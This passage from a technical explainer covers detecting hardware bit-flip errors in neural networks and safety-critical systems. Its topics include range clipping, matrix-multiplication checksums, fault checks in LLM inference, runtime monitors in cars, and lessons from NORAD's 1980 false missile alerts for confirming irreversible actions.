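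The limits on the A330's protections meant that the first pitch-down was close to the worst the filter could cause, and the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed the aircraft. But Airbus and EASA both warned that the A320's elevator movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure can withstand. The fault in L104 was therefore more dangerous than the loss of only 100 feet suggests.

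## Checks on calculations, outputs and irreversible actions

The filter on the Qantas A330 tested whether a value was plausible instead of calculating it a second time. Similar checks can protect a neural network and cost much less than a duplicate chip. Each check tests for a property that correct results share, such as a normal size, so it misses wrong results that also have that property.

### Range limits

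The most damaging bit flips make a number enormous. To guard against them, developers can record the largest and smallest values each layer of a network produces on ordinary images, then clip anything outside that range. If a layer's values never exceeded 20 and a fault turns 0.4 into 32,768, the software reduces the faulty value to 20. The value is still wrong, but the rest of the network can often tolerate an error of this size.

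Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, tested this method on eight networks. In one run, a fault changed a steering network's output from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees. With range limits, the output was 156.91 degrees. Across all tests, the limits reduced the share of faults that changed the output from 14.92% to 0.44% in image classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% in two steering networks. They added about 0.5% to the running time.

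This low overhead matters in a car. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that a car needs a result every 33 milliseconds, and they cite an object detector that takes 25.5 milliseconds to produce one. The remaining 7.5 milliseconds are too short to run the network again after an error, but long enough to clip values as it runs.

False alarms do little harm, because clipping a value that is only slightly too large rarely changes the answer. In one classifier running without faults, values exceeded the limits in 5 of 50,000 cases. False alarms could be more common for scenes unlike the training images.

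Chen and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, so they tested only errors in calculations. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also flipped bits in weights. They compared clipping a value to the limit with replacing it by zero. The table shows how often one flip in a weight's sign or exponent made a classifier wrong:

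| Network | No limits | Clip to the limit | Replace with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.7% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 11.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AlexNet | 10.9% | 5.0% | 0.1% |

Replacing an enormous value with zero works better than clipping it because the correct value is usually small. If the correct value is 0.4, replacing it with 0 leaves an error of 0.4, while clipping to 20 leaves an error of 19.6. A wrong weight also affects many values at once, so clipping can leave a large part of a layer at the clipping limit.

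A value outside the limits can also trigger an alarm. In these tests, about 99% or more of the flips that changed an answer pushed some value out of range. The alarm was less precise for flips in VGG-16's intermediate values, where about 18% of alarms came from harmless errors.

Range limits can't detect a wrong value of normal size. This is a serious gap when logic circuits are defective, because about half of the wrong values in the simulated GPU faults described earlier were zero. The limits also add little in networks that use 8-bit integers, because these networks already clip each layer's output to a fixed range, according to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026).

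### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and a checksum can reveal a wrong result even if the wrong number is of a normal size. Suppose a chip multiplies a matrix of inputs with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a matrix of weights with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of the result combines a row of inputs with a column of weights, so the bottom right entry is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The full result has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

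The columns of this result add up to 62 and 72. The chip can also get these sums without using the result:

1. It adds the two rows of inputs, which gives (4, 6).
2. It multiplies this row by the weights: 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62, and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.

The two rows of weights add up to 11 and 15, so the first row of the result should add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and the second to 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

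Now suppose one flipped bit turns 50 into 114:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual sum | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 114 | 157 | 93 |
| Actual sum | 62 | 136 | | |
| Expected sum | 62 | 72 | | |

The sums of row 2 and column 2 are both 64 too high, so the error is in the entry where they cross. Subtracting 64 from that entry, 114, restores the correct value of 50.

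For large matrices, the check adds little arithmetic. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and computing the expected sums adds about 34 million, or 0.05%. In practice the overhead is higher, because the chip also has to fetch and compare the extra data.

If a weight is already wrong in memory, the check may miss it. Suppose the weight 8 has become 12. The second column of the result then adds up to 30 + 66 = 96. The expected sum is also 96, because the chip calculates it from the same wrong weight. But if the software saved the weights' row sums, 11 and 15, when it loaded the network, the expected row sums of the result are still 41 and 93. The actual row sums are 49 and 109, so the check finds the error.

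### Rounding and false alarms

In integer arithmetic, any difference between the sums reveals a fault. *ReaLM* (2025) proposes ignoring differences that are too small or rare to affect a language model's answers, which avoids needless recalculation.

When a check compares two calculations of the same floating-point sum, it needs a threshold because rounding can make the results differ even on healthy hardware. A standard formula for the threshold multiplies the number of terms in each sum by the format's relative rounding error, and is valid only if the product is at most 0.01. For 4,096 terms, the product is about 0.0005 in 32-bit numbers but 32 in bfloat16, so the formula doesn't work for bfloat16.

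Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the rounding differences in about 20,000 fault-free bfloat16 multiplications instead. He set a threshold that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications, and then flipped single bits in the results:

| Flipped bit | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Upper half of the exponent | 83% |
| Lower half of the exponent | 69% |
| Sign | 78% |
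| Upper four bits of the fraction | 5% |
| Lowest three bits of the fraction | 0% |

Khosla decided in advance that the check should catch 90% of exponent flips, but it caught only 76%. The missed flips in the lowest bits are less worrying, because they change a number by at most about 3%. The threshold applies to one type of GPU and random test data, so other systems need their own measurements.

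False alarms take little computation to handle here too. If a language model does 224 of these multiplications each time it processes a long text, a false alarm will occur about once every 4,500 texts, and handling it only requires repeating one multiplication.

A very large error can make the difference between the sums infinite or NaN. Checking whether the difference exceeds the threshold misses the NaN cases, because a greater-than comparison with NaN is always false. Khosla's code initially had a mistake of this kind, which hid up to 14% of the errors in some tests.

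The check can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller if the chip compares the sums before it rounds the result to 16 bits, according to *V-ABFT* (2026).

### Results in large language models

*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) compares checksums with a simpler test. The test flags any entry in the result that is larger than the length of its row of inputs times the length of its column of weights, since a correct entry can't exceed that limit. In the example above, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and the column (6, 8) has length 10, so the limit is 50 and 114 must be wrong. If a flip turned the 19 into 3, the simpler test would miss it, but the checksum would catch it because the column would add up to 46 instead of 62.

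In four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the simple test detected 99% as many faults as the checksum. It slowed the models by less than 5%, compared with 6% to 13% for the checksum. Neither method raised a false alarm, but both missed some faults that changed the text. In the router of a mixture-of-experts model, where a small error can send a token to the wrong subnetwork, the simple test detected only 55% as many faults as the checksum.

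Developers can also apply checksums only where errors do the most harm. Huang and colleagues protected the layers whose output is no larger than their input, which do about 31% of the multiplication work. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults. They also generated the first token of each answer twice and compared the two, which caught 82% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by 3.4%. The comparison mostly missed errors in the attention cache, because both attempts used the same cache.

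Tests on real defective machines were much less encouraging. When Ma and colleagues added checksums to training on their 15 faulty machines, only one machine triggered them frequently. Ma and colleagues suggest that the errors may have been too small, may have occurred outside the multiplications, or may have become rarer because the extra work changed the load on the chips.

Two details weaken this result as evidence against checksums. Six of the 15 machines made no errors in the forward pass of a related experiment, so there may have been nothing to detect on them. Ma and colleagues also had to use 32-bit numbers, because the standard threshold caused false alarms on healthy machines in bfloat16. Still, injected bit flips are probably easier to catch than a defective chip's errors.

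### Checks on what the network reports

Other software can check a network's output against earlier images, the laws of physics or a second source of data. These checks don't depend on what caused the error, so they can also catch some of the mistakes the network makes when the hardware is working correctly.

Software could catch the error in the earlier lockstep example, where a fault changed the distance to a stopped lorry from 20 metres to 84, by comparing consecutive images. The distance in the previous image was 20.4 metres. For 84 metres to be correct, the lorry would have had to move 64 metres in 25 milliseconds, or about 2,600 metres per second, so the software can reject the new value and estimate the distance from earlier images.

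The software can't ignore new distances for long. If a damaged weight keeps producing distances of about 84 metres, the new values agree with each other, and the software needs a rule for when to accept them. The Qantas filter accepted new data after 1.2 seconds, when that data was wrong. The comparison also fails if the error is present when the lorry first comes into view, because there is no earlier distance to compare with.

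A false alarm here means ignoring something real. A child who runs out from behind a van also appears suddenly. If the software waits for three consecutive images before braking, and the camera supplies ten images a second, it loses 0.2 seconds, more than half of the 0.36 seconds to spare in the earlier braking example.

Physical limits are useful for checking commands. Suppose a car's tyres can push it sideways at no more than 8 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second, with 2.8 metres between the axles, the car reaches this limit when the front wheels turn by 1.4 degrees, so the software can safely refuse a command to turn them by 40 degrees. But an unwanted turn of 1 degree, which is within the limit, would push the car across a lane line 0.9 metres away in less than 0.6 seconds. A stricter limit would stop this error but might also prevent an emergency swerve.

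A monitor is a small separate program that can overrule a complex planner. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture. The monitor might follow a single rule: brake if the distance to the nearest obstacle is no more than

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + speed × reaction time.

At 30 metres per second, with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the stopping distance is 64.3 + 9 = 73.3 metres. The check does not restrict the planner while the obstacle is further away than that.

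Such a program is short enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it follows its rule, which they can't do for a large neural network. But the proof doesn't cover the assumptions behind the rule. If a wet road limits deceleration to 6 metres per second squared, the car hits the obstacle at 25 mph even though the monitor followed its rule. The monitor can run on lockstep cores and, like Zoox's collision checker, needs its own source of data, such as a radar.

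Unnecessary braking can be dangerous. If a monitor wrongly triggers an emergency stop in a car travelling at 30 metres per second, a driver 30 metres behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard will hit the car at a relative speed of about 23 mph.

### The NORAD false alarms of 1980

In June 1980, a faulty component in a computer system at NORAD, the US-Canadian military command that watches for missiles, twice produced false reports of a Soviet nuclear attack. The system used no neural networks, but it was meant to inform irreversible decisions.

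NORAD collected data from satellites and radars and sent its results to other command posts, including Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent test messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The component began writing 2s in place of some zeros.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the events to President Jimmy Carter in a memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). A six-second false alarm on 28 May led to no action. The one on 3 June lasted half an hour:

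| Time since the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Less than 2 minutes | SAC sends crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 missiles |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

No bomber left its parking position. Two US senators investigated the incidents, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), gives three reasons why officers soon doubted the warning. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts.

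After 3 June, NORAD changed its software to recognise the error. When a similar error occurred on 6 June, the new software didn't immediately identify it, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

The evidence points to a failing component rather than a particle strike. The same device produced all three false alarms within ten days, which would be very unlikely if random strikes were the cause. Investigators blamed a chip that cost 46 cents. But according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests. It is therefore clearer that the device caused the alarms than that this particular chip did.

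### Protecting the message

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by auditors for the US Congress, attributes the June false alarms partly to too few software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the false numbers, and NORAD staff could not see what the system was sending to others.

NORAD's three main changes were software that compared each outgoing message with the original data, a screen that showed what NORAD was sending, and line tests that no longer looked like attack warnings. The old test format was unnecessarily risky because a 0 and a 2 differ by one bit in common character codes, so a single wrong bit could turn a test message into a report of an attack.

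NORAD also added a stronger checksum to its messages. To catch this kind of fault, the system has to calculate the checksum before the message reaches the first part that might corrupt it, and the receiver has to test it. A checksum calculated by the faulty device itself would have matched the false numbers. A similar problem occurred on the Qantas flight, when the air data unit added a correct parity bit to a mislabelled value.

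### Independent evidence and human confirmation

The most useful evidence during the false alarms of June 1980 came from the satellite and radar sensors. The satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine and the radars detect the missile itself, so one fault is unlikely to make both wrong. SAC's original instructions were to alert the bomber crews after any sign of an attack. After the false alarms, the duty officer usually had to compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

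Independent sources can still be wrong at the same time. NORAD staff estimated that equipment produced false information two or three times a year. In the first half of 1980, the sensors made 69 detections that officers had to examine as possible threats. If three equipment errors a year last half an hour each, and 138 such detections a year last ten minutes each, an error and a detection will overlap about once in 30 years. The two would rarely match in detail, but officers might have only minutes to compare them.

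Hart and Goldwater credit trained staff with preventing any irreversible reaction. They could do this because they had information that didn't pass through the faulty device. A person who sees only the false message has little basis for rejecting it.

An earlier false alarm, in November 1979, came closer to reaching the president. Test data had entered NORAD's live warning system. Robert Gates, a former White House official, describes what followed in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. At three in the morning, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone that 250 missiles were on their way. In a second call, he heard that the number was 2,200. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches.

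Frequent false alarms also make human confirmation less reliable. Brown wrote to Carter that he was determined not to let false alarms lead people to ignore a real attack. Software agents that ask for permission have the same problem. If a user approves 200 actions a day and one in 100,000 is wrong, a wrong one appears about every 500 days, and by then the user has probably stopped reading the requests.

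It therefore makes sense to ask for confirmation only of irreversible actions, and to include evidence from outside the agent. In the earlier example, a fault made an agent delete backups older than 9 days instead of 90. A reviewer could easily approve "delete backups older than 9 days" by mistake, but would find it much harder to overlook a message from the backup system that the command will delete 356 of 365 backups.

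A delay can make the action reversible. If the backup system hides deleted files for 30 days before erasing them, somebody has time to notice the mistake. Developers could also have a second chip regenerate the command from the original text. It would need to rebuild the attention cache, since a copied cache could contain the same error. This would take too much computation to do for every token, but irreversible commands are rare.

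### When there is no time to wait

Some actions can't wait for confirmation. Hart and Goldwater defend SAC's decision to start the bombers' engines early because submarine-launched missiles could have reached the bases within minutes. Starting the engines had few drawbacks, was easy to reverse, and let SAC prepare for an attack while officers checked whether one was under way.

However, an escalation can continue after the reason for it has gone. On 3 June, a flying command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. A system that acts in stages also needs a way to cancel later stages.

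If a system must choose immediately, the choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, M the harm from failing to act and F the harm from acting on a false alarm. Acting is better if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M).

If hitting an obstacle is 100 times as harmful as braking for nothing, a car should brake when the probability of an obstacle is above about 1%. A mistaken nuclear launch would be so harmful that launching requires near certainty, even when waiting is dangerous.

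A car can also take a milder action while it checks. Suppose it is travelling at 30 metres per second and needs 0.2 seconds to confirm an obstacle. If it brakes gently during that time, at 2 metres per second squared, its stopping distance will be about 1.7 metres shorter. If the obstacle isn't real, the car will have slowed by less than 1 mph.

An airbag can't fire gently, and it has to fire within milliseconds. Hardware must therefore confirm the decision to fire, as the duplicate sensors and firing circuits do in the ISO example. If both circuits must agree, one failed circuit can stop the airbag from firing in a crash.
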